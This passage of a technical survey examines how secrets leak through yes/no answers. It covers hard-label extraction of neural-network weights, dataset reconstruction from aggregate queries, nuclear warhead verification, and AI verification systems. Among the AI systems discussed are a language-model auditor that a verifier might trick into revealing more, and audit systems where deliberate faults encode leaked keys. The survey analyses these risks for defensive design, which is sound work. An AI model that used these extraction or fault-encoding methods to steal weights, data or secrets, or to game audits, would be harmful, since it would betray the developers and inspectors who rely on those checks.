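The threat of punishment may also deter a cheat from starting, and a model by Aumann and Lindell relies entirely on this. A cheat there faces a fixed chance of being caught but may learn the other party's whole input if she isn't caught. Dual execution limits the leak to one bit per run even if the cheat doesn't mind being caught. In its basic form, however, it gives her the intended result before the test, so she keeps it even if the test fails. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding the result until the test has passed, or revealing it one bit at a time to both parties,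 but they did not prove either version secure.

Punishment also requires knowing who caused a failure and whether it was deliberate. Bob knows that he followed the protocol, but an outsider who sees only a failed test cannot tell whether he or Alice was responsible. Computers also make occasional errors, so a strict rule would sometimes end an honest collaboration. One design for AI verification, which cites Yen and Joye, therefore includes a budget for faults. But each allowed failure gives a cheat more pass/fail patterns to use. Over 100 runs, Alice can learn at most 6.7 bits if testing stops at the first failure, and at most 17.3 bits if it stops at the third.

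## Recovering models and datasets from limited answers

The attacks described so far recovered keys, passwords and other short secrets. An AI developer's main secrets, a model's weights and its training data, are much longer. Researchers have recovered both from limited answers, but only for small models and datasets.

### A network that returns only a label

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds a constant, the bias. In the networks discussed here, the neuron passes the result on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network returns the label with the highest score.

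Cryptographers noticed that this structure resembles a block cipher, which also alternates simple public steps with steps that depend on secret numbers. Their early attacks assumed that the attacker sees the scores. As the input moves along a straight line, the scores change in straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off, and each kink reveals something about that neuron.

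In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the label, such as "dog" or "car", which is one bit if there are two labels. The attacker can't see the kinks because the label is usually the same on both sides. The best earlier hard-label attack, by Chen and colleagues, had succeeded only on networks with up to four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) shows how to attack much larger networks by studying the shape of the boundary between labels.

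Suppose a toy network has two inputs, x and y, and one neuron, which outputs x + y − 5 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds y to the neuron's output and returns "cat" if the total is below 1, "dog" if it is between 1 and 3, and "bird" if it is above 3. The attacker knows none of these numbers.

With x set to 0, the attacker finds that y = 0 gives "cat" and y = 2.5 gives "dog", so the boundary lies in between. Halving the gap twenty times, as in the number game, locates the boundary to within 0.000003. Repeating this for other values of x gives the following picture.

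| x | Cat/dog boundary at y = | Dog/bird boundary at y = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

Both boundaries start flat and then slope downwards. The first bends at (4, 1) and the second at (2, 3). A boundary can bend only where a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker draws a line through the two points and gets x + y = 5. This gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.

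The sign matters, and the line alone does not show on which side the neuron is active. The formula x + 2y − 5 + max(0, 5 − x − y) produces the same totals, but its neuron is active on the other side of the line.

### Finding the weights of a larger network

Carlini and colleagues attacked a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It has 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, so its boundaries are flat pieces in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The attack works as follows:

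1. The attacker picks two random inputs with different labels and bisects between them to find a point on the boundary.
2. The attacker finds a second boundary point nearby and continues in that direction until the boundary turns away, which marks a bend.
3. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures how the boundary is tilted by changing one input slightly and bisecting on another to get back to the boundary. This takes one bisection for nearly every input.
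4. The attacker calculates where the two flat pieces meet. All the points where they meet lie on the surface at which one neuron switches.

One bend leaves a single direction of that surface unknown, just as a flat sheet can still rotate around a line drawn on it. A second bend from the same neuron usually determines that direction. The attacker doesn't know which bends come from the same neuron, but can test a pair by checking whether a single surface fits both. Two bends from different neurons almost never fit a single surface.

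To find the sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance each way to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the side where the neuron is active, it adds to the changes that reach later neurons, so the next bend usually comes sooner. In white-box measurements on this network, later neurons changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends. Once the attacker knows all the weights and signs in a layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer the same way.

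The network had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters (weights and biases). The team recovered the weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision. Finding the weights up to their signs took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours more. The earlier method would have needed 2^256 steps to find the signs.

These times are for a proof of concept that used information a real attacker would not have. The program calculated the tilt of the boundary from the weights instead of measuring it with queries, and it assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The times also exclude sorting the bends by neuron, which the team expected to take weeks if done naively. The experiment supports the mathematics of the attack, but it doesn't show how many queries a complete attack on this network would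 need.

### Complete attacks in 2026

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) appears to present the first complete attack that uses only labels against trained networks with several hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete attack to a later version of their paper, but it targeted an untrained network with weights chosen to make the signs easy to find.

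Ito and colleagues found the signs without further queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the tilt of the boundary when the neuron is active, so the tilt varies more in the neuron's direction on the side where the neuron is active. The attacker can calculate this variation from bends already collected. In a test that gave both methods exact data on 510 neurons, with 50 bends each, this method got 506 signs right and the walking method got 337.

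The team then attacked four small networks that classify images of handwritten digits or clothing, each with 16 neurons per hidden layer.

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Time to find weights, without signs | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 3 minutes | 100.0% |
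| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.7% |

The times do not include collecting the bends, which took almost all the queries. The attack recovered every neuron except those active for at most 1 percent of inputs. The team compared labels on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the last column doesn't show how well the copies agree with the originals on real images.

Each bend took about 265,000 queries, partly because measuring the tilt on both sides takes more than 1,500 bisections for an image with 784 pixels. The networks with four hidden layers have 13,546 parameters, or about 433,000 bits at 32 bits each, so the attack obtained at most 0.00008 of a bit per query. Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA obtained similarly little information per query in its opening search.

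Deeper networks take far more queries to attack. Two extra hidden layers added only 4 percent to the number of parameters, but the team collected 20 times as many bends to attack the deeper network. At one query per second, the attack on the shallower network would take about 170 years and the attack on the deeper one about 3,300 years. At a million queries per second, they would take 90 minutes and 29 hours.

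The same team had already questioned whether the attack stays manageable as networks grow. Carlini and colleagues had shown that the work it requires is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, except in cases they considered unlikely in normally trained networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Such a neuron rarely switches, so it rarely causes a bend, and finding one of these bends becomes exponentially harder with depth. The team developed a way to work out such a neuron's weights from bends in the next layer, but did not need it for its four test networks, where it found no such neurons.

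Other researchers are working on the remaining obstacles. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow sorting of bends with a method several orders of magnitude faster, and tests it on ordinary networks and on LeNet-5, a small network designed for images. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address the assumption that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers.

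### What the model attacks depend on

Carlini et al. and Ito et al. both assume that the network calculates with high precision and that the attacker can submit any numbers as inputs, including ones that could never come from a photograph. The attacker measures the tilt of a boundary by making tiny changes to individual inputs, and any errors carry over into the recovered weights of every later layer. A service that accepted only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, would make these measurements much harder. A verifier who checks only the record of a training run might not be able to submit inputs to the model.

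The target must also consist of fully connected ReLU layers, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Large language models also contain other kinds of layers and are much bigger. A model with 100 billion weights has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the network in the 2024 proof of concept, and about 7 million times as many as the networks in the complete attacks. Stealing a frontier model's weights through yes/no answers therefore remains impractical. But these results show that the label alone is enough in principle, so a developer who hides the scores for protection is relying on the attack being too difficult to carry out.

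### Reconstructing a dataset from averages

A dataset can leak through statistics about it, even if every statistic covers many records. Suppose four records, A to D, each have a hidden label of 0 or 1. A service refuses questions about a single record but reports totals for groups:

- A + B + D = 2
- A + C = 2
- B + C = 1

The second total shows that A and C are both 1. The third then gives B = 0, and the first gives D = 1. These three totals identify all four labels whatever their values, while three yes/no answers could not distinguish all sixteen possible combinations.

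*AuditLock* applies this idea, which goes back to Dinur and Nissim (2003), to an audit of synthetic data. The attacker knows which records are in the audit but not their labels, which are again binary. In each query, the attacker gives every record a random plus or minus sign. The service counts the labels as +1 and −1, multiplies each by its record's sign, and reports the average. Each answer is an equation in the unknown labels, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for all of them.

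In a simulation with 400 records, an attacker using 40 queries recovered 64 percent of the labels on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With 200 queries the average rose to 84 percent, though no run recovered every label. Half the runs recovered every label with 360 queries, and all of them did with 400. The attacker can choose the signs for every query in advance, so this attack does not need adaptive queries.

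These results come from least squares, a standard way of solving equations that does not use the fact that labels lie between −1 and +1. The more efficient method mentioned earlier uses this fact and needs about 0.6 answers per label, or 240 for 400 records.

Rounding the answers helps only if it is coarse. With 400 records, changing one label moves the average by 0.005. Rounding to steps of 0.015 raised the number of queries the better method needed from about 240 to about 280. Rounding to steps of 0.05 prevented full recovery in at least 19 of 20 runs, even with 480 queries. An attacker might still have learned most of the labels in those runs, since the test counted only perfect recovery.

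An attacker can also use the recovered labels to cheat the audit. The audit compares a model trained on synthetic data with one trained on real data and passes the synthetic data if the two perform about equally well on the protected records. The attacker can submit a model that looks up the recovered label for each of these records. This model makes no errors on them, so it passes if the model trained on real data is accurate enough, even though it has learned nothing useful about any other record.

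### From averages to verdicts

The answers in these simulations are numbers, but an attacker who learns only whether an average exceeds a threshold can find the average by bisection. For 400 records the average has 401 possible values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.005, so nine verdicts always identify it. An attacker who can't choose the threshold can get the same effect by adding a known amount to the statistic, if the service allows it.

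The attacker usually needs fewer than nine verdicts. With random signs, about 95 percent of the averages lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so an attacker who searches the most likely values first needs about 5.4 verdicts per average.

| Answers the attacker receives | Number needed for 400 labels |
|---|---|
| Exact averages, least squares | 400 |
| Exact averages, better method | about 240 |
| Verdicts, full bisection of those 240 averages | about 2,160 |
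| Verdicts, likeliest values first | about 1,300 |
| Verdicts, theoretical minimum for random labels | 400 |

With verdicts instead of numbers, this attack therefore needs roughly five to nine times as many answers. Even 1,300 verdicts are fewer than the 1,777 answers that Qin and colleagues needed on average to recover an unprotected Kyber768 key.

An attacker who can define the statistic freely doesn't need bisection. The attacker can give every record but one a weight of zero and ask whether the result is positive. This reveals one label per verdict, which is the theoretical minimum number of verdicts. A rule that every statistic must cover many records would block this question, but not the attack with random signs, where every statistic covers all 400.

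The number of verdicts needed still grows with the number of records. Learning one unpredictable yes/no fact about each of a billion training documents would take at least a billion verdicts. But an attacker may want to know only whether the training data contain a particular book, which a single verdict can reveal if the service allows that question.

### How the number of queries depends on the leak

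Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general relation between what each answer reveals and how many queries an attacker needs. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, and each query leaks at most I bits about the target, their lower bound is

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

queries. For a failure probability of 1 percent, this gives 7 queries at one bit per query and 665 at a hundredth of a bit. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million only triples the number, but halving the leak always doubles it.

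This formula cannot hold as a strict minimum in every case. One truthful answer can settle a yes/no secret with no chance of error, while the formula would demand infinitely many queries. It describes noisy answers better, such as the timings in the attack on Outlook Express. For a secret with K equally likely values, a second version of the bound takes the length of the secret into account:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2(K) − 1) / I

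For a 256-bit key and a 1 percent failure probability, this gives at least 253 queries with one-bit answers, close to what the simple counting rule requires.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared their relation, in which the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information leaked per answer, with attacks on seven language models. On logarithmic scales, this relation is a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the fitted slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. For non-adaptive attacks, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so leaking more information per answer did little or nothing to reduce the number of queries.

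Despite that difference, questions chosen in advance can still be unsafe. The non-adaptive attacker in these tests kept rewording the same request until it worked and did not use the information in the replies. The attacker in *AuditLock* also chooses its questions in advance, but it then combines all the answers and recovers every label.

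## Go/no-go checks in nuclear warhead inspection

Inspectors want to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead, but the country that owns it, called the host, must not reveal its design. Designers of nuclear inspection equipment therefore chose yes/no answers deliberately, whereas web servers gave attackers such answers by accident.

Past treaties between the United States and Russia avoided this problem by limiting deployed strategic weapons, a limit inspectors can check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would require checks on the warheads themselves, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012).

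### A machine in place of an inspector

*CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology* (Sastre, 1988) starts from a deliberately unrealistic arrangement in which an impartial inspector examines a vehicle without restriction, reports one bit (whether it contains contraband) and then loses all memory of the visit. The inspecting country learns only the answer, even though the inspector can use every detail to reach it. Sastre, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed replacing this inspector with a machine that displays only what both countries have agreed to and stores nothing afterwards.

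This arrangement is now called an information barrier. A radiation detector measures the object, a sealed computer compares the result with an agreed standard, and a green or red light shows whether the object passed. The standard can be a set of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or a template, which is a stored measurement of an object that the inspectors already accept as genuine. The host knows the attribute thresholds, so it knows exactly how much material it could remove and still pass. Cheating is harder with a template, but a match shows only that the inspected object is like the one used to make the template.

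Sastre's rules guarded against several kinds of leak that later broke encryption servers. Every measurement takes the same amount of time, so its length reveals nothing about the readings. The screen shows as little as possible, and inspectors cannot choose where the detectors go.

Sastre also used the difference in what the two countries stand to lose. The harm from a leaked design is immediate and permanent, while inspectors lose little if they discover a deception a few days later. The host therefore checks the machine for hidden transmitters before the inspection. The inspectors take it home afterwards and check it for tampering before accepting the result.

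### CIVET and TRIS

Brookhaven built a prototype of CIVET in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a germanium detector that measures gamma-ray energies at high resolution, connected to a purpose-built computer that releases only a go/no-go result.

The computer has no operating system, and its only memory is four removable cards. One contains the program. The inspectors supply a second card, which contains check codes for every word of the program, and the processor stops if a word doesn't match. The host controls the third card, which contains the template, but the machine can't read the template without data from the inspectors' card. The fourth is working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. To check the chips, the two sides can pick some at random from a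 large batch and take them apart.

The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories, uses a coarser, sodium iodide detector. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how TRIS reduces each gamma-ray spectrum to 17 numbers, subtracts the background radiation and compares the result with the template. The test statistic is roughly the average squared difference, measured in units of the expected error. TRIS confirms the object if this statistic is below 4, so an object would still pass if each of its 17 numbers was just under two standard errors off. Staff at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, have used a similar system since 1994 to identify plutonium components in containers.

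TRIS has two processors separated by a steel plate. The "red" one handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one runs a keypad and a four-line display. Once the red processor has secret data, the two exchange only whole-number codes, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. The black processor translates each code into a fixed message. By the counting rule, a system with eight possible messages could leak at most three bits per message, however much secret data the red processor held.

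The host supplies the machine, because protecting the design takes priority. The inspectors therefore need other reasons to trust it:

- They type in a number, and TRIS hashes its firmware together with that number. The result must match the hash from an identical machine with firmware known to be correct.
- Each side supplies a random seed, and TRIS combines the two into a key for signing the template. Neither side can work out the key from its own seed, so neither can replace the template unnoticed.
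- A scanner examines the steel case for holes in about ten minutes and identifies it by the random crystal patterns in its welds.

### Proving that the machine does nothing else

These checks still do not prove that the machine has no hidden function. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* (2010) reports that a logic chip in the first TRIS contained data that the software check did not cover. The unit that sorted the detector's signals was also outside the protected case. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third version, which keeps the division into red and black sides.

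Vanier and colleagues' paper on CIVET includes the findings of an outside review by Russian specialists, who listed ways to cheat with such a machine. Someone could disguise a memory chip as a capacitor, or hide a battery to power a transmitter. A hidden instruction in the program could produce a false result whenever the detector picked up a particular radioactive label on the object. The reviewers recommended checking visitors' glasses, rings and hearing aids, and measuring any voltage left in the circuits after the power was off.

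The reviewers praised CIVET's simple hardware and lack of an operating system. But its programmers had used Microsoft compilers and another commercial package, and the reviewers could not get a description of either. They recommended using several barriers in sequence.

The problem remained open long after that review. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) wrote that trusted information barriers had "so far proved difficult to realize". Hamel (2019) argued in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* that any system that records a spectrum carries some risk of leaking it, even behind a barrier.

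### Detectors that always give the same reading

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed never measuring the secret. They had explained the idea with marbles in 2012. Suppose Alice has two bags of 37 marbles and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice empties her bags into the last two buckets, which hold 412 marbles each, and Bob counts 449 in both. He is fairly sure that the bags were equal, but he can't work out the 37 because he never saw the 412.

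In warhead inspection, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The inspectors place the object in a neutron beam, in front of detectors filled with a gel that holds tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a lasting bubble, so the count adds up over several exposures without any electronics. The host exposes each detector beforehand, out of the inspectors' sight, so that a genuine warhead will bring the total to an agreed number, here 1,000.

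| Bubbles | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host (secret) | 380 | 150 | 540 |
| Added with a genuine warhead | 620 | 850 | 460 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added with a fake | 740 | 850 | 460 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,120** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The detectors would also show a total of 1,000 with nothing in the beam. Real counts vary randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The preload varies in the same way as the measurement, so inspectors can't learn anything about the warhead from the size of the variation either.

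A dishonest host could prepare preloads that fit a fake. To prevent this, the host offers a set of preloaded detectors for each object, including a reference warhead, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. If there are n objects and a mismatched set passes with probability β, the host escapes detection with probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. Repeating the test with new preloads reduces it to about 3.6 percent.

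Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. They compared the bubble counts for a genuine pattern and four fakes with the agreed total of about 1,200.

| Object | Chance that a genuine object would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Genuine pattern | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | below 10^−16 |
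| One steel cube added or removed | 3 × 10^−16 or less |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The test rejects results below an agreed threshold. The last fake would fail at a threshold of 5 percent but pass at 1 percent.

### A pass reveals nothing, but a failure can

Philippe and colleagues point out that the inspector could have generated the readings for a genuine object before the inspection, by drawing random counts around the agreed total. The inspector therefore learns nothing about the design from the readings. Like any answer that the inspector can predict if the host is honest, they are evidence only of honesty, and they are useful because a dishonest host could not reliably produce them.

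The inspector can choose the viewing angle and the beam energy. Before the inspection, the host prepares preloaded detectors for each combination of angle and energy, then presents the ones that match the inspector's choice, so the expected total is the same for every choice. Authenticated encryption protects a server in a similar way, since the server rejects every altered ciphertext in the same way.

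This protection disappears when a check fails. In the example, detector A's 1,120 bubbles show where the fake differs from the genuine warhead and by how much. A cheating host is responsible for this leak, but Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues found in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015) that an honest host could also leak information. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show the secret preloads, which are the complement of the warhead's image. A slightly misaligned object would leave visible edges.

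Small errors can also leak information through tests that the object passes. Suppose a misalignment always adds five bubbles to one detector's total of 1,000. The normal variation of 32 hides this in a single test. Averaging over 400 tests shrinks the variation to 1.6 and exposes the five extra bubbles, much as repeated timings revealed a password in the attack on Outlook Express. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before counting the bubbles, which hides where a deviation occurred. They were unsure whether the remaining variation could reveal something.

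Inspectors would also want to see the bubble detectors reject a fake, to be sure that they can, but this demonstration would expose part of the preload. An information barrier doesn't have this problem, because its red light looks the same for every failure. However, the barrier requires trust in electronics, and the bubble detectors don't use any.

Marleau and colleagues add that a failure may be deliberate, because a host might want to keep others uncertain about its weapons. Cankaya's AI verification design, which borrows from arms control, leaves open how to tell malice from malfunction.

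Neither method alone can establish that the reference object is a warhead. If every object were an identical empty container, they would all match. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspectors choose, but someone must then guard the reference continuously and bring it to every later inspection.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid recording the secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that used an "encrypting foil" to physically disguise the measurement. It treats information barriers as one of several approaches.

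*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a way to track warheads through records instead of radiation measurements. Countries commit to data about their warheads and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the data comply with a treaty. The paper reports a working prototype and a simulation of the protocol, but a proof about records cannot show that a container's contents match its record.

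Diplomats are also practising how to negotiate verification. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes a three-day workshop at which 25 participants from nuclear and non-nuclear states simulated a negotiation. The centre argues that verification needs political and diplomatic expertise as well as technical expertise.

### Few measurements and no free questions

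Warhead inspectors would get far fewer answers than attackers of encryption servers. Marleau and colleagues estimate that one bubble measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and that inspectors are unlikely to make many more than tens of measurements per object. Fifty go/no-go results could reveal at most 50 bits, while recovering an unprotected Kyber768 key took 1,777 answers on average. That limit would be higher if inspectors examined hundreds of warheads of the same design, since every result would concern the same secret.

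How much inspectors learn depends more on the agreed procedure than on the number of measurements. Suppose they could choose a new threshold each time they tested a warhead's plutonium mass. Starting from a range of 0 to 8 kilograms, they could halve it with each answer and find the mass to within about 30 grams after eight measurements. If a treaty fixed the threshold, eight measurements would only confirm repeatedly that the mass was above the agreed minimum.

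The host's staff are also present throughout and can stop the measurement if they see an inspector depart from the procedure. By contrast, the servers that Bleichenbacher's attack exploited answered strangers automatically.

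## How far the attacks carry over to AI training verification

Warhead inspectors would get a few dozen measurements, all compared with the same agreed threshold. Proposals for AI verification would give the verifier more freedom. One 2026 design is meant to check millions of computations a day, and another lets the verifier write the questions.

### Hashes first, samples later

The design with millions of daily checks is a working draft by Cankaya, who asks experts to point out its mistakes. It assumes an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. Under its example rules, states must report AI systems during and after training and may run only systems on an approved list. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computing power used to train a model, reveal too little about whether a state obeys such rules, so the verifier needs evidence about individual computations.

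The system collects evidence all the time but examines only a small part of it:

1. Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. They hash it in small batches without interpreting it and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the taps send nothing else. It keeps the traffic, along with a manifest that lists what each range of hashes contains.
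3. At any later time, the verifier challenges a random sample of the hashes over a one-way link.
4. The prover puts the matching data into an auditing environment inside its own data centre. At least three computers there receive it: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-executes the computation and runs a program that looks for violations.
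6. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves only if they agree.

Several details address the kinds of side channels that defeated encryption servers. The taps send no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Before sending out a verdict, the prover's equipment converts the light signal in the fibre to an electrical one and back, which removes hidden variations in the light. The equipment can also release verdicts in batches or at random times. The verifier's equipment receives a copy of the outgoing signal, so the prover cannot change a verdict without the verifier noticing.

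Re-execution needs fast chips, which are too complex for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple computer send such a chip the inputs of a computation but withhold the result that the prover claimed, so that a corrupted chip cannot fake a match.

Cankaya works through these steps for a single request to a finished model. Training is harder to monitor because much of the traffic stays inside the cluster. The taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample internal links that carry far more data.

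### How much one fault can reveal

The verifier's computer handles the prover's data unencrypted, but it can't send any of it out, because the prover sees all the output and nothing leaves without agreement. It can still give a wrong answer on purpose, in which case the auditing environment releases nothing and the verifier notices the missing verdict. As in a safe-error attack, whether a verdict appears can depend on a secret. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and wants both sides to agree beforehand on the rate above which faults would be suspicious.

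One bit per fault is too low an estimate if there are many checks, because the verifier also learns which check failed. Suppose the developer picked setting number 437 from a known list of 1,000. The verifier's computer reads the setting from the data, answers the first 436 checks correctly and answers the 437th incorrectly. That one fault reveals the setting, or about 10 bits. Erasing the computer's memory between checks would not prevent this if the setting appears in the data for every check. Instead of counting checks, the computer could derive a number from the hash in each challenge and give a wrong answer when the number matches the setting.

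By the counting rule, the most that a given number of faults can reveal is the logarithm of the number of ways to distribute them among the checks:

| Faults allowed | Among 3,000 checks | Among 1,000,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 2 | 22.1 bits | 38.9 bits |
| 5 | 50.8 bits | 92.8 bits |
| 10 | 93.7 bits | 177.5 bits |

Fifteen faults among a million checks are enough to leak a 256-bit key, if the key is in the data, because the choice of which checks fail can encode it. A technician might easily blame a fault rate that low, 0.0015 percent, on the hardware. A fault budget therefore has to account for the number of checks as well as the number of faults, unless the environment merges many checks into one verdict and so hides which ones failed.

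The verifier may need only hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period to get useful evidence, far fewer than the millions a day in the draft's list of requirements. Cankaya calculates that if 1 percent of the prover's computations break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1 percent, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. These sample sizes don't depend on how many computations the prover runs, but they assume that a check always detects a violation.

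An ordinary failed check can also release more than one bit, because the verdict may identify the hashes of the suspicious data. If a challenge covers 1,000 hashes, identifying one of them takes about 10 bits. The prover has more reason to accept this leak, since an honest prover should rarely cause it.

Cankaya relies on the verifier wanting to remain undetected. With three computers, a result that differs from the other two should help investigators see where the fault is. But a government could practice causing faults on a replica of the system until they looked like malfunctions.

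### An AI auditor with four possible answers

Rowstron, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wanted to answer questions that re-execution can't, such as whether a company's code implements the method the company describes. In his system, Agentic Witnessing, a language model inside a trusted execution environment reads the prover's files and answers the verifier's questions.

The prover first hashes every file and gives the list of hashes to the AI auditor, so it can't change a file halfway through. It also limits each session, in Rowstron's example to 40 questions and 50 file requests per question. The verifier's own language model breaks a broad question into true/false ones, choosing each based on earlier answers. The auditor searches the files and answers. A filter outside the auditor's model then blocks everything except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", in case the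 verifier tricks the model into saying more. The auditor and the prover sign a running record of their exchanges.

The limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits, but seven of the 21 audits in Rowstron's own tests took more than 40. The audits took between 23 and 54 questions, and a limit high enough for the longest one would allow a leak of 108 bits.

The tests used 21 published computer science papers whose code is public, but treated the code as private. The verifier asked five broad questions about each. Two questions depended on the paper: whether the code implements it, and whether there is good evidence that the code produced its results. With the right papers, 37 of the 42 answers to these two questions were "yes", and Rowstron looked at the code and considered the other five answers correct. When the verifier received the wrong papers, all 42 answers were "no".

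The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete and tested. Giving the verifier the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. A developer could therefore pass or fail such a question partly by chance.

Rowstron also gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a programming tool with full access to the files. Its answers differed from the audit's on 11 of the 105 questions, but not on the two about the paper. In one case, the audit had reported insecure home-made cryptography, but Gemini CLI found no sign of it. Agreement between the two is weak evidence of accuracy because both used the same Google model.

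These tests show that four-way answers can support a useful audit, but they provide little evidence about secrecy. The test computer lacked the necessary hardware, so Rowstron emulated the trusted execution environment, and the auditor sent the contents of files to Google's model outside that environment. A formal proof covers the secrecy of the files against an attacker on the network, but it only models whether the attacker obtains the files, so it cannot measure how many bits leak through the answers. Rowstron included a test of how much information someone could extract, but the system rated that test as low quality when it audited its own code.

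Response times are another possible leak. The auditor took between 16 and 126 seconds to answer each of six simple questions about Rowstron's code, making 2 to 13 file requests per question. It generally took longer when it had to read more. Rowstron expects random network delays to hide this and suggests a constant response time, such as 20 minutes, for anyone still concerned. The attack on Outlook Express overcame similar delays by repeating each measurement, so a constant response time seems safer.

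### Plans that both sides sign

*Auditor in a box*, an online post with a working prototype, also puts a language model inside a trusted execution environment but gives the verifier less freedom. Both parties first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, all instructions to the model, all code and the output format. A simple program at the end can limit the output to one bit per run, whatever the model does.

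In the prototype's example, a user uploads her chat messages and an AI company may ask what share of them concerns work. The box releases only the totals, with a minimum group size of three. The prototype runs such plans on real hardware, but anyone can sign in as either party, and no attacker has tried to break it.

Under the post's proposal, someone the model wrongly accuses can appeal by making a small change to the data and rerunning the check, or by asking the box a second question. For example, a flagged reference to a public figure might turn out to be the internal name of a product. Because appeals can correct false accusations, the post suggests making the model oversensitive so that it misses fewer violations.

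Appeals leak information. Each one adds at least one more verdict, and a permanent log records a summary of each successful appeal. A verifier who provoked a false alarm about the product name could learn that the product exists, because the prover would have to explain the alarm. The one-bit limit applies to each run, so it doesn't cap the total that an accusation and its appeals reveal. An oversensitive model would produce more false alarms and so more of these explanations.

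### What the attackers needed

The attacks on encryption worked because several conditions held at once. The attacker could choose the queries and repeat them easily. The secret stayed the same, and some structure, such as malleability, connected the answers to it. The secret was short, or the attacker could find it piece by piece, and nobody noticed or stopped the queries in time. The proposals involve three kinds of check, which meet these conditions to very different degrees.

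| Condition | Re-executing a sampled segment | Questions the verifier writes | New programs run on stored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions | Only the choice of segment | Yes, using earlier answers | Yes, within what the prover approves |
| Fixed secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, for as long as the evidence exists |
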